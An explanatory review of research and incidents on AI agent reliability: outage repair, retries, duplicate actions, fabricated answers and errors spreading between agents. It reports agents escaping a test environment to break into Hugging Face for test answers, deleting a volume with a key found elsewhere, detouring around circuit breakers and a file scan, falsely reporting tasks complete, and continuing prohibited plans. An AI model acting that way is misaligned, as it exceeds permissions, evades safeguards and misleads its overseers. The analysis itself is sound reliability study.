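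The two-week trial is also a weak test of safety. If an agent's diagnosis is dangerously wrong in 1% of incidents, there is about a 60% chance that the team sees no such mistake in 50 alerts. A noisy alert that everyone ignores is also the least likely to coincide with a serious outage, when a wrong diagnosis matters most. When Amazon's assistant misdiagnosed the October 2025 DynamoDB failure, engineers recognised the error, but an agent with permission to act might have started repairing the wrong thing.

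### Hochstein's prediction

In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) responds to Tane. He accepts that agents will fix many incidents, but he is concerned about the complicated one they can't fix. Tane expects the agent to page a person at that point, whereas Hochstein expects it to try a repair that makes things worse, then perhaps another. When people finally join, they face the original problem, which was already too hard for the agent, and everything the agent has done since. They may even have to counteract the agent's changes while it keeps making more.

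Hochstein's reasoning comes from control theory. A controller that can handle many different situations has to be complex, which is why a language model could in principle do this job where a simple script could not. But the more complex the controller, the harder it is for people to predict. He doesn't expect better models to solve this, since they may be more capable and less like a human colleague.

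He cites a talk by OpenAI about its agents' security incidents as evidence that agents behave unexpectedly. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes the best known of these, in which two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to get answers to an internal test. The models were working on a hacking challenge, so the incident is weak evidence of how an agent would repair a database. The PocketOS case supports his point better, because the task was routine and few engineers would have searched an unrelated file for a key to delete a volume they had not checked.

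Simple automation has already produced the kind of struggle Hochstein describes. In October 2025, AWS engineers had to turn off automatic failover because it kept removing working capacity. They could do this because the failover followed known rules and had an off switch. An agent with an engineer's permissions may have many ways to act, so operators need one reliable way to revoke all its permissions at once.

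No public incident yet matches the whole prediction. At PocketOS the agent made things worse before any person got involved, but it did so in one step, and Crane did not have to work against it afterwards. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer at Starkey Hearing who has written a paper on repeated repairs by agents, told TechTarget that an agent can make one wrong decision and then worsen the situation with further actions based on it. Like the prediction, this is an argument about what could happen. Companies rarely publish small incidents, so the lack of a public case is only weak evidence against either claim.

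### What repair benchmarks can settle

Benchmarks test agents on this work without risking real customers. IBM's ITBench, introduced in 2025, and Microsoft's AIOpsLab run small applications on real servers and deliberately introduce faults. The agent gets logs, measurements and a command line, and has to find the fault or restore the service. SREGym is a newer benchmark of the same type. In the original ITBench paper, the best agents resolved 13.8% of the outage scenarios. Those agents used models that are now nearly two years old, so the figure does not show how well current agents perform and does not refute Tane.

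A higher success rate would not refute Hochstein either, because his prediction is about the incidents that agents fail to fix. Suppose two agents each take ten minutes per attempt and fix 80 of 100 incidents, while an engineer working alone needs an hour per incident. When the first agent fails, it leaves the system unchanged. The second leaves the system unchanged in 15 cases and makes it worse in five, each of which then takes an engineer six hours.

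| First responder | Average outage | Longest outage |
|---|---|---|
| engineer alone | 60 minutes | 1 hour |
| agent that never makes things worse | 22 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| agent that makes 5% worse | 37 minutes | 6 hours 10 minutes |

Both agents score 80% and shorten the average outage, so a team that reviews the average each month will be satisfied with either. Brooker described the same trap with retries. With the second agent, the average stays below an hour unless the worsened outages last longer than about 14 hours. If they lasted two days, as at PocketOS, the average would exceed two and a half hours.

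The example is favorable to agents in one respect, because the incidents they fail to fix will tend to be difficult ones, which take an engineer more than an hour even if the agent has changed nothing.

A benchmark could measure the difference by recording the state of the system before and after each failed repair, and by counting actions that destroy data or cut off healthy parts. If harmful repairs occur independently, an agent has to complete about 300 trials without one before its operators can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. The first version of AIOpsLab had 48 problems, and only some required a repair. Repeating the same problems gives more data but doesn't cover the unfamiliar outages that worry Hochstein.

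Until such figures exist, companies can limit how long a failed repair delays an engineer's response. If an agent makes six ten-minute attempts before it asks for help, an engineer joins an hour late and has six changes to untangle. If it must page an engineer after its first failed attempt, the delay is ten minutes and there is one change to undo. In the example above, that rule would wake an engineer for 20 incidents in 100. This keeps most of the benefit Tane wants, provided the agent can detect that its repair has failed. An agent that mistakes a failed repair for a successful one will not page anyone, so the check has to come from outside the agent, for instance from the alert that triggered it.

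## Experiments on what agents do when a tool call fails

Repair benchmarks test whether an agent can fix a broken service. In another group of experiments from 2026, researchers place a program between the agent and its own tools to make a chosen call time out, fail or return wrong data, then record what the agent does next. Because they know what happened to each call, they can count duplicate actions and false reports that might go unnoticed in a real outage. Most of the services are simulated, and many of the models are small or about a year old, so the exact failure rates matter less than the causes of the failures.

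### How often agents repeat a failed call

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families on 24 tasks such as booking travel and managing files. In most of the 1,920 trials, one call went wrong in one of four ways: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter, or a plausible but wrong value. Afterwards, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of trials, depending on the fault. They made three identical calls in a row in only 0.8% to 1.8% of trials.

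The higher figures don't show that the agents were stuck, because some tasks need several calls to one tool anyway and Kraishan gives no comparable count for trials without a fault. Extra steps are a better guide to the added load. A timeout added about half a step and a renamed parameter nearly two, in tasks that typically need seven calls. But each fault occurred only once, so these trials can't show how many calls an agent would make to a service that stays down for an hour.

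Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) came closer to that situation in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, where they had a coding agent try to fetch data from a service that always refused access. The agent made an average of 7.7 requests with an 8-billion-parameter model and 3.8 with a 32-billion-parameter model. A client library that retries only temporary errors would have stopped after one request. The averages are rough because they come from only six tasks per model.

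Agents also make the opposite mistake. When a tool returned a temporary error that a retry would have fixed, five of the first six models Woo and colleagues tested repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one never did. Errors normally appear inside the tool's reply. The researchers also restated them in a new user message, with a sentence of advice on whether to retry, correct the call or stop. This raised success after explicit errors by 10 to 14 percentage points on the public benchmark ToolMaze, but made no measurable difference on Kraishan's tasks. In all 12 runs where the service refused access, the agent now made one request and reported the problem.

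Part of the gain comes from telling the model what to do, but that advice could do harm in an overload. The program that adds it treats "Service Unavailable" and "Too Many Requests" as temporary errors, for which the advice is that a retry should succeed, with no mention of a delay. If thousands of agents received that advice while calling an overloaded service, their retries would help keep it overloaded.

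Whether a retry can work depends on the fault. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, classified 57,240 GitHub discussions about tools that use the Model Context Protocol. Of the failures whose duration they could classify, 91% lasted until someone fixed them. The true share is probably lower, because people rarely report faults that clear up in seconds.

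### When a retry is justified

A timeout leaves an agent unsure whether its request took effect. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) isolates the decision a model makes after being told that a call timed out and a lookup found no result. The call might never have run, might still be running, or might have finished without showing up in the lookup yet. The benchmark counts a retry as justified only if there is proof that the original attempt ended without effect, or if the retry reuses the original idempotency key.

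The four tasks involved software work, such as publishing a release. The prompt explained how keys worked and included the original key, so the right choice was to retry with that key. The researchers added a second key that did not belong to the request to some prompts, and varied only its description. The table shows the choices of GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model.

| Description of the second key | Retried with the right key | Retried with the wrong key | Left the matter open |
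|---|---|---|---|
| no second key | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 of 40 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 of 40 | 0 | 18 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 of 40 | 11 | 19 |

The larger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time. Three new phrasings of each kind produced a similar gap for Luna, which chose correctly 27 times out of 120 with "recovery key" and 113 times out of 120 with neutral wording. Luna's mistake is understandable because the label "recovery key" sounds like a recommendation. But the prompt gave the same rules each time, and retrying with the wrong key creates a duplicate unless the original call never ran.

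The order of the options also mattered. In prompts without a key, Terra and GPT-5.4 chose "retry" 17 to 27 percentage points less often when it came first in the list.

The test covers one decision, with the models' reasoning turned off, so it is weak evidence of how often a complete agent goes wrong. In a similar single-decision test, GPT-5.6 Sol left the matter unresolved all 128 times, but it behaved differently in longer tasks, where it could keep acting after the first decision.

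### Duplicate actions

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on such longer tasks. In 25,930 runs, agents charged customers, sent emails and deployed software through six simulated services. Their instructions were to perform each action exactly once, and a hidden ledger recorded the actions that took effect. The table gives results for the six strongest models.

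| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| it took effect but the reply got lost | timeout | 0.5% |
| it took effect but the service reported an error | server error | 8% |
| it was delayed and took effect 90 seconds later | timeout | 56% |
| the network delivered it twice | success | 74% |

When the request succeeded but the reply was lost, these agents usually looked up the record, found the charge or email and did not repeat it. Two weaker models produced duplicates in 18% of such runs. When the request was delayed, the same lookup found nothing, so the agent retried and both requests took effect. GPT-6 Astra did best in that case, with duplicates in 25% of runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol produced them in 65%. When the network delivered a request twice, the agent saw no error to prompt a check.

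In 90% of the runs with a duplicate charge, the agent reported the task as complete. This failure is silent because a person reading the agent's report would have no reason to look for a second charge.

Fixed retry rules did worse than the models. Li also tested a client that automatically retried timeouts and server errors up to three times, as common client libraries do. The share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, because the client retried before the model saw any error, repeating requests that had already taken effect. Developers who give agents tools that make payments or send messages should therefore turn off automatic retries for those calls unless an idempotency key protects them.

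### Checking before retrying

In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) used a wrapper, a program around the tool, to check unclear results instead of leaving the check to the model. The wrapper looks up whether the action has taken effect and retries, with an idempotency key, only if the lookup shows that it has not. They tested the wrapper with Google's Gemini Flash-Lite on two tasks, activating a customer's account and recording an invoice, with 25 runs for each combination of task, method and fault level.

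At the highest fault level, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 72% to 20% on the first task and from 76% to 20% on the second. Success on the first task rose from 64% to 100%. In a separate comparison, a version of the wrapper that checked but never retried succeeded in about 80% of runs, compared with 72% for the full wrapper and 58% without it. Most of the benefit apparently came from the check, and each retry was another chance to create a duplicate.

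These gains overstate what a wrapper would add to a current agent. The researchers had told the agent that lacked the wrapper to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. Strong models check even when they have no wrapper. Li tested a similar wrapper on newer models and found little benefit. Claude Opus 5.5 performed every action exactly once in 77% of runs with or without the wrapper, and a weaker Microsoft model improved from 59% to 62% with it.

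Li also proves that checking alone can't always prevent duplicates. Suppose a request times out and will either never run or run ten minutes later. During those ten minutes, every lookup comes back empty in both cases, so the agent can't tell them apart. If it always completes the task within five minutes when the request will never run, it must also retry within five minutes when the request is only delayed, and the delayed request then creates a duplicate. A better model would have the same problem, because its lookups would also come back empty.

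Waiting longer before the check works only if the delay has a known limit. When requests were always 90 seconds late, waiting two minutes brought the success rate to 99%. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, the success rate was only 84% even with a one-hour wait, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes. With the same delays, using idempotency keys on every action resulted in a 92% success rate in under a minute.

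Keys were the most effective remedy in Li's experiments. In the original setup, only billing and one social media platform accepted them. When every service accepted them, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% of runs, and agents attached keys in 98% of runs without being told to. A key doesn't work if the agent changes it on the second attempt, but this was rare. None of the 432 retries of delayed requests that reused the original key caused a duplicate. Nearly all the remaining duplicates followed a first attempt without a key.

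A check can also give false confidence. Agents created fewer duplicates when they had no way to look up an action (13%) than when they could look it up (about 30%), because without a lookup they usually asked a human operator. The simulated operator always knew the answer and replied in 15 minutes. Real staff would be slower in a large outage, with many agents asking at once. In another test, GPT-6 Sol received a message that a wrapper would check before any retry. The model then asked the operator less often, and duplicates from delayed requests rose from 50% to 71%.

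Checking before a retry can also add load to an overloaded service, because the lookup is itself a request. An agent that checks first may send two requests instead of one. Neither study measured the load on the service.

### Whether a failed attempt spoils the next one

Codex and most other agents keep a failed call in the context, the text the model reads before its next step. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, proposes a model of context contamination, in which a failed attempt left in the context raises the error rate of the next one. A task has n steps, each of which fails with probability e, and an attempt succeeds only if every step does:

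P(success) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With ten steps and a 5% error rate, an attempt succeeds 60% of the time. Suppose a failed attempt in the context raises the error rate to 15%. Later attempts then succeed only 20% of the time. If the agent clears the context after each failure, every attempt has the same 60% chance, and the average number of attempts is

1 / 0.60 ≈ 1.7

If it keeps the failure, it makes one attempt at the lower error rate, and in the 40% of cases where that fails, it needs an average of five more:

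1 + 0.40 / 0.20 ≈ 3.0

The number of tool calls grows less sharply, because an attempt ends at its first failed step and contaminated attempts fail sooner. Leaving the failure in the context instead of clearing it raises the average from about 13 calls to about 19, an increase of 41%. If contamination works this way, an agent that struggles with a faulty service will also send it more requests.

Yang models repeated attempts using published scores from Verdent, a coding agent that solved 76.1% of a set of programming problems on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If every attempt had a 76.1% chance of success, three attempts should solve 98.6%. Yang calculates that each later attempt would need an 11.3% chance to produce the published 81.2%, and reports that the model fits with an error below 0.001. But the 11.3% comes from those same two scores, so the fit is guaranteed and does not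 test the model.

Differences in problem difficulty explain the scores equally well. Suppose there is no contamination, and Verdent always solves 73% of the problems and has an 11.3% chance per attempt on each of the rest. It then solves 76.1% on the first attempt and 81.2% within three, which match the published scores. Yang's other data favour this explanation. The agent USEagent started each attempt afresh, so a failed attempt couldn't affect the next one. It solved 33.2% of problems on the first attempt and 49.5% within five, far below the 86.7% expected if it had the same chance of solving every problem. Yang attributes that gap to difficulty but doesn't rule out the same cause for Verdent.

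In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested the idea more directly on six very small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The models chose among four possible calls, and their probability of choosing the call that failed rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 once the context included the call and its error message. Most of the increase came from the text of the call, which the models tended to copy, and the error message made little difference. This supports part of Yang's assumption, at least for models this small.

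Gumaan's results do not support Yang's advice to clear the context, however. Clearing it led to more exact repeats of the failed call than any other method Gumaan tried, and the success rate stayed the same. The models always chose their most likely output, so the same context led to the same mistake. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. An instruction not to repeat the call did not help.

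Woo and colleagues found another danger in deleting failures. After an error that no retry could fix, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped in 95% of cases when the failed call stayed in the context. When they deleted the call and added a note about the failure to the user's earlier message, the model stopped in only 2% of cases. When they kept the call and put the note in a new message, it stopped in 100%. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B failed in the same way, but the other models did about equally well on average with either version of the note. The evidence therefore favours changing how the context presents a failure over erasing it, but none of these experiments used a frontier model.

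### Wrong data and invented results

In Kraishan's trials, agents treated a tool call's result as a problem 91.3% of the time when the tool returned an error, but only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked, so some of the apparent detections may be false alarms. Instructing two Claude models to check each result made no measurable difference.

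*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) measured what agents tell the user after a fault. The researchers injected nine kinds of fault while agents using two Llama models, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 worked on 30 tasks with real files and databases. Of the 2,100 runs with a fault, 17.3% ended with a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact. The rate ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for the smaller Llama model, but it depended more on the kind of fault than on the model.

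| Fault | Correct | Wrong answer stated as fact | Reported failure or gave no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

In one run with partial data, a tool returned only half the rows of a table. The agent added them up and reported revenue of $32,000, when the true total was $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues call this fabrication, although the agent invented nothing and its arithmetic on the incomplete data was correct. Agents less often gave a figure after a tool had rejected the request for data, which is closer to what people usually mean by fabrication.

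An experiment that changed only what the same call returned confirmed the effect of partial data. Agents gave wrong answers in 35.2% of runs after partial data and in 16.0% after an explicit refusal. In 91% of the runs with partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once, so such faults are unlikely to cause a retry storm. However, wrong figures can end up in whatever uses the agent's answer.

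Claude Sonnet 4.6 monitored each run after an error appeared and could tell the agent to change course, while a program checked whether the figures in the final answer matched the tools' output. With these checks, wrong answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8%, and correct ones rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. When the tools returned partial data, wrong answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of the 324 partial-data runs, the monitor never acted because no error had appeared. The program's check also misses this problem, because a total based on half the rows still matches the rows the agent received. A tool could prevent this mistake by stating how many rows a complete response contains, so that a simple program could compare that number with the number received.

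The monitor averaged 6.4 model calls per run, compared with 11 steps for the agent. If many tools failed at once, monitors like this could raise demand on the model's provider by roughly half.

Completion rates miss much of the damage that faults cause. Iannillo and colleagues injected faults into 25 tasks, in the proportions they had found on GitHub. Agents still finished at least 88% of runs in every setup, but the average score for completing the task correctly fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. A model with 120 billion parameters lost as large a share of its score as one with 20 billion. Greater capability may still help, since both models came from one family and DeepSeek-V4 had a low rate of wrong answers.

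Real services produce silent faults too. *SilentProbe* (2026) describes a "silent drop", in which an API ignores a filter and returns a larger but still plausible set of results. Cloudflare's clean-up job acted on such a reply in February 2026.

### Why a circuit breaker on one tool may not be enough

*Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) gives each of an agent's tools its own circuit breaker and routes work around any tool whose breaker is open. This works well if the alternative tool uses a different service, but several tools may rely on the same service.

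Suppose the shop's agent can get a stock figure through a lookup tool, a general database query or the command line, all of which read the same overloaded database. The lookup tool's breaker opens after five failures. The agent then tries the query tool, whose breaker has recorded no failures, and after five more it turns to the command line. The database receives up to 15 calls from this agent, when the first breaker should have limited it to five. With 200 such agents, it receives up to 3,000 calls instead of 1,000. The later calls may also make the database do more work, since a query the model writes itself may search a whole table.

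Such detours can also skip a safeguard. In an example from *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026), an agent must scan a file before uploading it. If the scanner is down, the agent may find another scanner or use a tool that uploads the file without a scan. When Kaynar and colleagues let agents change the permissions on files the agents could not read, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. This workaround is useful if the restriction is a mistake, but operators open a circuit breaker on purpose.

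None of these experiments measured how many calls reach a shared service by other routes, so the size of the problem is unknown. The safest place for the limit is in front of the database, where it applies to every route. A breaker shared by all the tools that use the database would also work, but only if the developers know which tools those are. It could also help to include in the error message that the stock database is overloaded and when to try again. If the message mentions only the lookup tool's failure, the agent may try another tool that uses the same database.

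Developers can also cap the total number of calls an agent may make in one task, across all tools. The cap has to be high enough for normal work. Kraishan stopped each trial after 15 calls, and 23% of the trials without any fault reached that limit.

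## Experiments on how errors pass between agents

An agent that adds up half a table and reports the total as fact misleads the person who reads its report. If the reader is another agent, it may put the wrong total straight into a budget or an order to a supplier. Agents can come to share a fault in three ways. One agent may take another's false output as fact. A shared memory, document or network may carry the fault between them. Agents that run on the same or similar language models may also make the same mistake without communicating.

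### A chain of five agents

Suppose the shop reorders stock with five agents in a row. One reads the sales records, the next forecasts demand, and the others choose quantities, write the order and send it. Each is right 95% of the time when its input is right, and nobody checks. The order is correct only if all five are right:

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

Nearly one order in four is wrong, although each agent errs only once in twenty.

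Adding a checker after each agent that catches and corrects half of the errors lowers the error rate at each step to 2.5%, and 88% of orders are then correct. A single checker at the end that corrects half of the bad orders does about as well (89%) with a fifth of the checks, but it has to recognise a mistake that an agent may have made four steps earlier. If this final checker can reject bad orders but not correct them, 77% of orders go out correct, 11% are rejected and 11% go out wrong.

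Checkers can also introduce errors. Each one here removes errors from 2.5% of outputs, so it does more harm than good if it spoils more than about 2.6% of the correct ones. Adding a second checker at each step raises the success rate from 88% to 94% if it catches half of the errors the first one missed, but doesn't help if it misses the same errors.

The calculation assumes that no agent corrects a mistake it receives and that every mistake ruins the order. Real agents sometimes notice errors, so a team may do better than calculated.

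### Two measures of error amplification

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams given the same total budget on six benchmarks, including financial analysis, office tasks and software repair. In an independent team, the agents work alone and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. In a centrally coordinated team, a lead agent divides the work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate.

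The paper defines error amplification in two ways. The task-level measure is the team's failure rate divided by a single agent's. The trace-level measure uses the agents' logs to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. The task-level figures below follow from the average success rates.

| | Single agent | Independent | Centrally coordinated | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
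| Tasks solved | 46.6% | 37.0% | 46.3% | 47.7% |
| Task-level amplification | 1 | 1.18 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| Trace-level amplification | 1 | 17.2 | 4.4 | 7.8 |

The 17.2 cannot mean 17 times as many wrong results, because the single agents already failed 53.4% of tasks, and a team that failed every task would fail only 1.87 times as often. The paper's introduction encourages this misreading by describing individual mistakes that "cascade to the final output". *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows more generally that if n agents err independently and any surviving error spoils the result, the team fails at most n times as often as one agent. The main comparison used teams of no more than four, so under these assumptions they could fail at most four times as often.

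The figure is also weak evidence of how errors spread, because independent agents never read one another's work. They did worse partly because nothing corrected their errors, and perhaps also because each had only a share of the budget. In the paper's statistical analysis, trace-level amplification had no clear effect of its own on success.

In a separate and more informative count of factual errors, teams that checked their work made 22.7% fewer errors than single agents on average, while independent teams made 4.6% more. Checking therefore helped, but by much less than the half assumed in the chain of five.

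Whether a team did better than a single agent depended mostly on the task. Central coordination raised success in financial analysis from 35% to 63%, because agents could research different aspects of a company in parallel. But central coordination cut success from 57% to 28% in a Minecraft planning task, where each step depends on the last. The agents used much of their budget on messages about a job that one agent could finish in three steps.

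### Why teams miss errors

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied seven popular frameworks for building agent teams, on more than 200 tasks. Six experts helped to develop a list of 14 failure modes in three groups: flaws in system design, misunderstandings between agents, and missing or inadequate checks. The teams' existing checks were often weak, and adding another improved results by 15.6%. The list classifies failures but doesn't measure how far each error spread.

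*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two cases in which an error got past several agents that were estimating probabilities. In one team, later agents never checked whether the evidence from earlier ones had any substance, and the team ended with a confident estimate. In another, the agents did check one another's views, but their criticism led an agent with a correct minority view to give it up.

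Operators may not notice either kind of failure. *MAESTRO* (2026), which tests the reliability of agent teams, finds that faulty runs often finish without a clear error signal. The language models that judged the runs afterwards also disagreed about what had gone wrong.

Most of the teams in Cemri and colleagues' study shared a workspace and a coordinating program. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at agents that belong to different owners and keep their own records. Some failures on Cemri and colleagues' list, such as a lost conversation history, don't occur in this setting. Others on the list change their meaning, because the same act may serve one owner faithfully and be a failure for another. Some failures not on the list occur only in this setting, because they require separate owners, private records or a sandbox.

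### How a false claim spreads through a group

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted one false claim in teams of agents and counted how many agents came to rely on it, excluding those that mentioned it only to reject it. The claim eventually reached all agents in teams with a central agent, 98% in teams where all agents talked to each other, and 92% in layered teams.

They describe the spread with two numbers. In each round, β is the chance that one agent's output leads a reader to adopt the claim, and δ is the chance that an agent drops it. If each agent has k readers, then early on the number of agents that hold the claim is multiplied each round by

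1 − δ + β × k

For teams in which every agent talked to every other agent, the best fit was a β of 0.37 and a δ of 0.025. In a team of five, each agent has four readers, so the factor is about 2.5. Even if every agent dropped the claim after one round (a δ of 1), the factor would be 1.48 and the claim would still spread. In this model, later self-correction isn't enough to stop the claim, so agents have to be less likely to adopt it in the first place. Xie and colleagues added a layer that traces each claim back through the messages and intervenes when necessary, which kept the false claim from taking hold in at least 89% of runs.

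The claims were planted, so the experiment shows what happens after an error, not how often agents produce one.

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, seem to find the opposite. In chains of three agents, each revising the answers before it, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.42 to 0.27, while factual accuracy slipped from 78.9% to 76.9%. But each model's published average scores match those for one position in the chain, which indicates that GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama-3-70B third. Since Llama had the lowest score for unsupported claims, the improvement may come from the change of model, with revision contributing little, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

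A false belief may also be harder to remove than to prevent. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that beliefs in simulated populations spread further when agents formed close clusters, and that an established belief persisted under conditions that would have kept it from starting. Similarly, the overload in the retry example cleared only after demand fell well below its normal level. Giving agents a suitable belief in advance made them resistant to new ones. At the extreme, they accepted nothing from other agents, so they would also reject a true correction.

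Some of this spread can be predicted from the individual agents. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) altered the information that agents received and measured how much each agent's output changed. They combined these measurements along six kinds of workflow to predict how strongly an error would affect the final answer. The predicted and measured rankings had a correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored the individual agents. A developer could use this method to find the weakest agent in a team. Giving retrieved documents to the agent it selected raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points compared with teams that got no documents, but this doesn't show that the choice of agent mattered, because the documents alone could explain the gain.

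### Agents that kept each other running

For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents real email accounts, a chat server, file storage and a command line. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail.

Early on, two agents seemed to be stuck in an endless conversation, and their owner panicked and shut one of them down. It turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then tried to create a real loop, in four ways:

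1. They asked an agent called Ash to keep checking its files until nothing changed. It stopped after about three minutes.
2. They asked Ash to write the time of each check into the file it was monitoring, so that every check caused a change. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete.
3. They had Ash compare notes with another agent, Flux. Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself, but it sorted out the confusion and ended the conversation after about six minutes.
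4. They told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with a thought and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days.

In the last case, the agents used about 60,000 tokens, the units of text that models process. They used fewer than 7,000 a day, so the cost was small. They also went beyond the request by designing a protocol for coordinating agents, and Flux set up a background job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

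The loop ran because someone had told both agents to always reply, so it isn't evidence that agents fall into loops unprompted. Shapira and colleagues note that their agents rarely took the initiative. Faulty scheduling software may have contributed, but the agents still waited for explicit instructions after the researchers fixed their setup. The background programs are more worrying in practice, because an ordinary monitoring request produced them and nobody would have known to stop them.

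The conversation continued without growing because each message produced exactly one reply. In a group of five agents that all answer every message, one message produces 4 replies, then 16, then 64, and more than a million in the tenth round. If each agent answers only some messages, with probability r, a message produces on average

4 × r

replies. The exchange dies out if r is below 25% and grows if it is above. Adding agents to a channel lowers that threshold, so a reply rule that is safe for three agents may be unsafe for thirty. A cap on the number of automatic replies in a conversation would end the loop at any group size.

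### Shared documents, memories and networks

Unlike a message read only when it is sent, a stored error can mislead agents that start work weeks later. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that errors spread when agents save unverified claims and later retrieve them as facts. It recommends recording each claim's source.

In one of Shapira and colleagues' tests, an agent's memory contained a link to a set of rules that an outsider could edit. When the outsider changed the rules, the agent followed the new ones and tried to get other agents to shut down. It also sent the link to another agent without being asked, so any later edit could have affected both.

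The same channels carry useful knowledge. An agent called Doug taught another, Mira, to download research papers. Doug's download command failed because the website required Mira's cloud server to pass a test for human visitors, but Doug then suggested another link that worked. Elsewhere in the study, one agent warned another that a request looked like manipulation, and they agreed on a safer policy. Cutting off communication would therefore stop warnings as well as errors.

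Malicious text can also spread by itself, like a computer worm, if it persuades each agent that reads it to pass it on. *Mind Viruses* (2026) tests such text on a small imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The test agents saw posts from only six others, on a narrow range of subjects. The researchers think ideas spread much more easily in this setting than on the real site, so success in the test would not show that the same idea could spread there.

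Agents may share a channel that nobody intended. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) examined software that runs many agents at once, each in its own container, a sealed-off environment on a shared machine. Using one program's default settings, they started a small service in one container and read its data from another. Three test messages arrived intact, but turning off the receiving container's network blocked them. An operator who assumes that separate containers can't communicate would miss this dependency.

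Wu and colleagues also tested whether agents continue another agent's bad plan. In 20 scenarios with working tools, agents took over a task whose previous steps had led up to a prohibited action. The four setups carried out the action in 40% to 95% of scenarios. On normal tasks, they did harm in at most one scenario in 20 (0% to 5%), so the true rate could still be above 10%. Agents continued a harmful plan more often than they obeyed a direct request for the same harm, by 5 to 45 percentage points.

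If 40% of the agents that receive such a plan adopt it, and each adopter passes it to three others, then each adopter leads to 1.2 more on average and the plan spreads, whereas with two recipients the average is 0.8 and the plan dies out. The 40% may be too high for ordinary messages, because the test presented the plan as work already in progress. Wu and colleagues say they have not demonstrated a cascade that runs by itself.

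The largest known populations of interacting agents were seen in incidents. Wu and colleagues cite an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Separately, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's made about 18,000 posts on a public wiki, some of which gave answers to tasks or ways around restrictions. These agents had separate assignments, so their owner had not set them up as a team. The records don't show how they found the same board. One may have told others, or many may have found it independently because they had similar tasks and ran on similar models.

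### Different models, same mistakes

An operator may try to avoid shared mistakes by having a different company's model check the work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this helps, using hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. The measure was how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Set of questions | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
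|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

The chance figures assume that models are equally likely to pick each wrong answer, which is rarely true. People also share misconceptions, and an error in the answer key would make two correct models look wrong together. The excess agreement therefore doesn't prove that the models share a defect. But a checker that makes the same error as the model it checks will miss it, whatever the cause.

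A checker's operator needs to know how often the checker errs on the same questions as the model it checks, as well as how often their wrong answers agree. Suppose a second model answers the same questions as the first and raises an alarm whenever their answers differ. If the second model is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the first, and gives the same wrong answer a third of the time when both are wrong, it misses about 3% of the first model's errors. If instead it is wrong on half of the questions the first model gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those, it misses 30%, although its overall accuracy may be unchanged.

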